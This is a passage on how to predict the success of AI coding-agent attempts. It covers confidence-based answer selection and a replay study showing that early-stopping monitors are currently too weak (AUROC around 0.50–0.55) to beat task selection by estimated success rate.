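Adding the record improved the ranking slightly but did not improve the Brier score. However, the predictors used simple features of the text, and a reviewer who understood the work might notice much more. A user with a new task has no earlier outcomes to consult and often needs a result from the first attempt.

Knowing how hard a task is doesn't help choose between several attempts at it. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) uses a model's confidence to choose among its answers to the same question, and points out that a score that is the same for every answer is useless for this, even if it separates easy questions from hard ones well. Deciding whether to abandon an attempt halfway also requires some sign that it is going worse than a new attempt would.

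Early warnings of that kind are currently too weak to be very useful. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded coding attempts under a fixed token budget and counted how many tasks were solved. Choosing tasks by their estimated success rate and token use worked better than abandoning attempts that looked likely to fail. Stopping early became worthwhile only when the monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93, while early monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55.

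The replay removed each task as soon as an attempt solved it, which assumes a reliable check that detects every success. A developer with a good set of tests has one and can try again after a failure. Users without such a check don't know when to stop trying. They may learn from the agent's record that it solves a certain kind of task half the time, but they still have to decide whether to use the result in front of them.
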